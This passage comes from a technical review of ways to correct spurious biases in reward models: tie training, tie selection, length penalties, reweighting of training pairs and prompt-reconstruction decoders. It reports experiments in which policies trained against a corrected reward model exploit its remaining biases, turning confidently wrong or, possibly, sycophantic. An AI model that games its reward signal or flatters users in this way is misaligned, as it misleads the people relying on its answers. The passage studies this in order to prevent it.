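The extra data alone can't explain the improvement, because both kinds of tie added the same amount of data and the informative ones helped more. It is less clear that the final model was unaffected by the irrelevant features. If it were, it should do about equally well whether the correlation is absent or reversed, unless one set of hotel pairs is harder. It did 4 points better when the correlation was reversed.

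The two accounts of the experiment also differ on what share of the data had to be ties. Thornley and colleagues say 30%. The paper gives a setting of 0.3 but defines it as the share of ordinary pairs, which would make the share of ties 70%.

Developers could collect ties by letting annotators say that two answers are about equally good. Thornley and colleagues believe that some companies already do this but throw the ties away. Anthropic's researchers did something similar in 2022 when they dropped the pairs with the weakest preferences.

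However, annotators may share the bias that the ties are meant to remove. If they unknowingly give long answers a half-point bonus, they will call it a tie when a long answer is worth 1.0 and a short one 1.5, and training on that tie will teach the reward model the same bonus. A commenter on Thornley and colleagues' post raised a version of this problem. The reply was that, although tie training can't improve on the best judgement available, careful judges could supply ties that correct the errors of hasty ones.

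Another option is to train on pairs in which the worse answer has more of the spurious feature, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did with vagueness and jargon. Thornley and colleagues note that such training can go too far and make the model penalize the feature, whereas a tie has no further effect once the two scores are equal. Ties can also reduce the weight on features that nobody has thought of, as long as some of the tied answers happen to differ in them. This would be a major advantage, but the hotel experiment didn't test it, because the researchers knew which features were irrelevant and built the ties accordingly.

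### Choosing which ties to use

Some ties are more useful for training than others. If the model already gives both answers the same score, training on the tie changes nothing. *Selective Tie Learning*, an October 2026 follow-up by three of the same researchers and a new co-author, therefore examines which ties to choose when a developer can train on only a few.

The more exact of its two methods estimates how much each tie would reduce the model's reliance on spurious features. This takes into account how the other weights would readjust, so it needs gradients and an estimate of the curvature of the loss. The cheaper method trains a model on the ordinary pairs, scores both answers in every tie and picks the ties with the largest gaps. If the differences in spurious features follow a suitable bell curve, the expected benefit of a tie with gap m is proportional to

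m × tanh(m / 2)

where tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. A tie with a gap of 2 is then worth about 12 times as much as a tie with a gap of 0.5.

The researchers made each tie by taking a chosen answer and altering its spurious features. In one task, they used pairs of safe and unsafe answers and inserted an emoji into both, usually more often in the safe one. The test data reversed this pattern. Each tie paired a safe answer with a copy that had no emojis. The table shows accuracy on the reversed data after training on 500 ties:

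| Task | Random ties | Ties with the largest gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

On the hotel task, 300 ties chosen by their gaps were more useful than 750 chosen at random. The approximate method did about as well as the exact one on hotels and better on emojis. In a third experiment, the researchers trained a small neural reward model on artificial data, and its accuracy was about 7.5 points higher with 500 selected ties than with 500 random ones. This was the closest test to an ordinary reward model, though the inputs were numbers, not text.

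Selecting ties by gap could cause problems outside these controlled tasks. If a developer has a language model shorten answers to make ties, some of the short versions may lose a necessary step. A good reward model would correctly give those pairs large gaps, and the selection rule would then pick these faulty ties first. *Selective Tie Learning* lists constructing reliable ties as an open problem.

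### Trading length for confidence

When the ties reduced the length weight from 0.27 to 0.08, the quality weight rose because the model relied more on quality to predict people's choices. The calculation would be the same if the second feature were a confident tone instead of quality. Ties between responses that differed only in length would then raise the confidence weight from 0.27 to 0.36, and a developer who checked only for length bias would see only an improvement.

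Lamparth and colleagues call this kind of exchange reward bias substitution. They study corrections, such as a length penalty, that reduce a score's reliance on one feature. They argue that substitution can happen only when the spurious features are correlated with one another and partly informative about quality, and when the policy produces answers unlike the ones used to check the correction.

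Correcting a score for length can lead the policy to replace long answers with confident wrong ones, even if the correction leaves the score's other preferences unchanged. Suppose a policy can give a careful, correct answer of 200 tokens, which scores 3.0, or a confident wrong answer of 50 tokens, which scores 2.5. If it starts out equally likely to give either and the KL coefficient λ is 0.5, the optimal policy gives the careful answer 73% of the time. A penalty of 1 point per 100 tokens changes the scores to 1.0 and 2.0. The average length falls from 160 tokens to 68, as intended, but the optimal policy now gives the wrong answer 88% of the time, up from 27%.

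Lamparth and colleagues looked for this effect in a real policy. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a Skywork reward model with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. The reward was

reward model's score − penalty × tokens / 100

with a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points and four training runs for each.

| Measure | No penalty | Highest penalty |
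|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (questions with free-form answers) | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change, and the rate at which the model gave in to users did not change significantly. Reinforcement learning without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty must have caused the damage.

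The experiment is good evidence that correcting one bias can harm a policy in ways that a check on length would miss, but it is weaker evidence about the mechanism. Lamparth and colleagues think that optimisation pressure moved to confidence, since a length penalty discourages hedging and reward models tend to score confidence highly. But a model that has to be brief may also leave out reasoning it needs to reach the right answer, which would lower accuracy even if the reward model didn't favour confidence. The penalty was also blunt and heavy, at up to 8 points per 100 tokens, so the result doesn't show that a more careful method such as ODIN would cause the same harm.

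A penalty on length might also encourage flattery. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts whose writers had asked whether they were in the wrong and had been judged at fault by Reddit users. Responses that sided with the writer were about 125 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for the model and the post. Penalizing length could therefore replace a length bias with sycophancy, but the training experiment found no significant rise in sycophancy.

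### Checking a correction in the policy

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing policies trained with and without it. The outcome depends on the true reward, meaning the quality that developers actually want, and on the spurious features that the correction didn't target:

| True reward | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Contaminated success |
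| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

A change in either direction counts, so a correction that shortened answers and also made them less flattering would be a "contaminated" success.

The researchers prove that a benchmark can't always distinguish these outcomes. They construct four cases with the same reward model, correction and benchmark answers, but different starting policies. Every benchmark measurement is identical across the cases, even if it includes the true reward of each answer. Yet training produces a successful correction in one case, a contaminated success in another, a substitution in the third and an overcorrection in the fourth. No benchmark score can therefore guarantee a good result for every policy. The proof doesn't rule out that a benchmark can help predict the result for a particular policy, especially if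 the test answers resemble the ones that policy writes.

A second proof shows that measuring the true reward and all the spurious features in the policies' own answers is enough to identify the outcome. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because those quantities define each outcome. But developers rarely have the true reward for open-ended answers, and they can measure only the spurious features they have listed.

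Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward model for best-of-N selection or a short round of policy training, preferably with two different starting policies, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. They also recommend reporting any change in the overall size of the scores. Doubling every score leaves a reward model's accuracy unchanged but has the same effect on policy training as halving λ.

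Lamparth and colleagues tested Huang and colleagues' correction, which had greatly reduced the pooled correlation between length and score, with best-of-N selection. The length-adjusted win rate fell below that of the uncorrected reward model in two cases and rose above it in two others. Accuracy on grade-school maths fell by 3.6 points for one reward model. They also surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough evidence to establish success by their standard. Twelve reported better policies but did not fully check other spurious features, and 13 did not measure the effect on true reward in a policy. The other five had at least one setting in which true reward fell, although for two of them this appeared only in the researchers' own tests.

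### Reweighting the training pairs

A developer who has a benchmark for a bias can use it to decide which preference pairs deserve more weight. *Patterning in Practice* does this with RM-Bench, whose hard comparisons give the wrong answer the more elaborate style. The researchers first trained a reward model from Google's Gemma 2 9B on the Skywork pairs. They then sampled many slightly altered copies of its weights and calculated, for each training pair,

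susceptibility = −covariance(benchmark loss, pair's loss − average training loss)

If the copies that fit a pair better also do better on the hard comparisons, the susceptibility is negative, and giving that pair more weight should reduce the loss on hard comparisons. Each pair has one susceptibility for each part of the benchmark. The researchers aimed for better results on hard comparisons and worse results on easy ones, solved for the weights that should produce them, and trained a new reward model on the reweighted data.

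The request for worse results on easy comparisons is deliberate, since a preference for elaborate style helps a reward model there. One version of the target used the three difficulty levels, and another also separated them by subject, making 15 parts. The results are averages over five training runs:

| Accuracy | Original weights | Three-part target | Fifteen-part target |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, easy | 87.6% | 73.6% | 82.0% |
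| RM-Bench, normal | 70.6% | 69.1% | 71.2% |
| RM-Bench, hard | 42.4% | 56.6% | 52.6% |
| RM-Bench, overall | 66.9% | 66.4% | 68.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% | 73.1% |

With the three-part target, the gap between easy and hard comparisons shrank from 45 points to 17. Style affected the reward model's scores much less, but the model was no better at identifying the right answer when styles matched. The gain on hard comparisons was similar to SteerRM's largest reported gain of 13.2 points. The target and these comparisons both came from RM-Bench, so RewardBench 2 is a more independent check. Scores there fell by 1.4 and 4.3 points.

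Because each weight belongs to a particular pair, the researchers could investigate side effects. The three-part version did badly on safety prompts that a chatbot should answer rather than refuse. The researchers traced most of this problem to a small class of training pairs and confirmed the cause by removing their effect, which led to the finer target. The weights also worked for smaller and larger Gemma 2 models without being recalculated, and partly for Llama 3.1 8B. This suggests that the weights reflect something about the data, not just one network.

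### Recovering the question from the answer

Two earlier methods tried to reduce the influence of spurious features without correcting for each one separately. RRM, which Tianqi Liu and colleagues published in 2025, adds training pairs that break the link between people's choices and features unrelated to the prompt. Some are neutral pairs, which are similar to ties but have a label that favours neither answer instead of a randomly chosen winner. Crome, introduced in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, adds training examples in which features that should matter have been changed, so that the reward model learns to depend more on those features.

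Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, instead measured how well an answer reflects what the prompt asked for. They reasoned that you can usually guess the question from a relevant answer, while padding and flattery could belong to almost any question. They trained a simple decoder to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in the answer. For each prompt, they used four answers from different sources so that the decoder would learn what the answers had in common and ignore their differences in style.

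The decoder's error then enters the reward model's training loss:

loss = −ln(1 / (1 + e^(−(score gap + k × error gap))))

Both gaps are the chosen answer's value minus the rejected answer's, and k sets the strength of the correction. Under ideal conditions, the new reward model's score equals the ordinary model's score minus k times the decoder's error. Suppose the ordinary model scores a padded answer 0.5 points higher than a direct one, and the decoder's error is 0.8 higher for the padded answer. If k is 1, the new model scores the direct answer 0.3 points higher.

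Safe refusals are an exception, because "I can't help with that" reveals little about the question. Lu and colleagues therefore turn off the correction when the chosen answer's error exceeds the rejected answer's by more than a set amount.

In a test of the decoder, GPT-4o mini rewrote 300 chosen answers in a different style while keeping the facts. The decoder had a lower error on the original in up to 87.7% of cases. Training on four answers per prompt worked better than training on four times as many prompts with one answer each, which supports the idea that comparing answers helps the decoder ignore style. The decoder did no better than chance at telling chosen answers from rejected ones. A wrong answer can reveal the question as clearly as a correct one, so the decoder can't replace preference data.

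The decoder may partly measure length. If extra words make the prompt harder to reconstruct, the correction works like a length penalty and could have the same side effects. Lu and colleagues' theory also assumes that spurious features are independent of the prompt. Length fits this assumption poorly, because Bu and colleagues found that people's preference for longer answers varied with the subject.

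The correction raised a Gemma 2 9B reward model's accuracy on RewardBench from 83.2% to 86.8%. Lu and colleagues also report that best-of-N selection with their reward models produced shorter answers and higher length-adjusted win rates.

### What each repair needs and how it was tested

The table compares the repairs by what a developer has to supply, what happened to accuracy, and what the researchers tested.

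| Repair | What it needs | Change in accuracy | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie training | Equally good answers that differ in spurious features | None on ordinary hotel pairs | DPO-trained policy choosing between two hotels |
| Length penalty | The name of the bias and a way to measure it | TriviaQA fell from 56% to 41% | Policy trained with reinforcement learning |
| Patterning | A benchmark that exposes the bias | RewardBench 2 fell by 1.4 or 4.3 points | Reward-model benchmarks |
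| Causal decomposition | Several answers to each prompt | RewardBench rose by 3.6 points | Benchmarks and best-of-N selection |

The accuracy figures come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The length penalty looks worst partly because Lamparth and colleagues looked for harm in a trained policy's answers. If they had tested the same penalty on a benchmark of pairs, they would have seen less length bias but not the drop in factual accuracy.

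Causal decomposition and tie training seem most likely to work on biases that nobody has identified. For tie training, only theory supports this, because every tie in the language-model experiments targeted a known feature. Selective Tie Learning depends even more on knowing the bias, since its ties come from a transformation that changes only chosen features. Patterning can work on any bias that a benchmark measures, even if nobody knows which property of the text causes it.

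Neither tie training nor causal decomposition has undergone the kind of test that revealed the length penalty's weaknesses. The hotel policies only chose between two listed options, so that experiment couldn't show whether they would write overconfident or flattering answers. Best-of-N selection lets a reward model choose among complete answers, but only those the starting policy generates. A direct test of each repair would train two copies of the same policy, one against the original reward model and one against the repaired version, then compare the factual accuracy, confidence and sycophancy of their answers.
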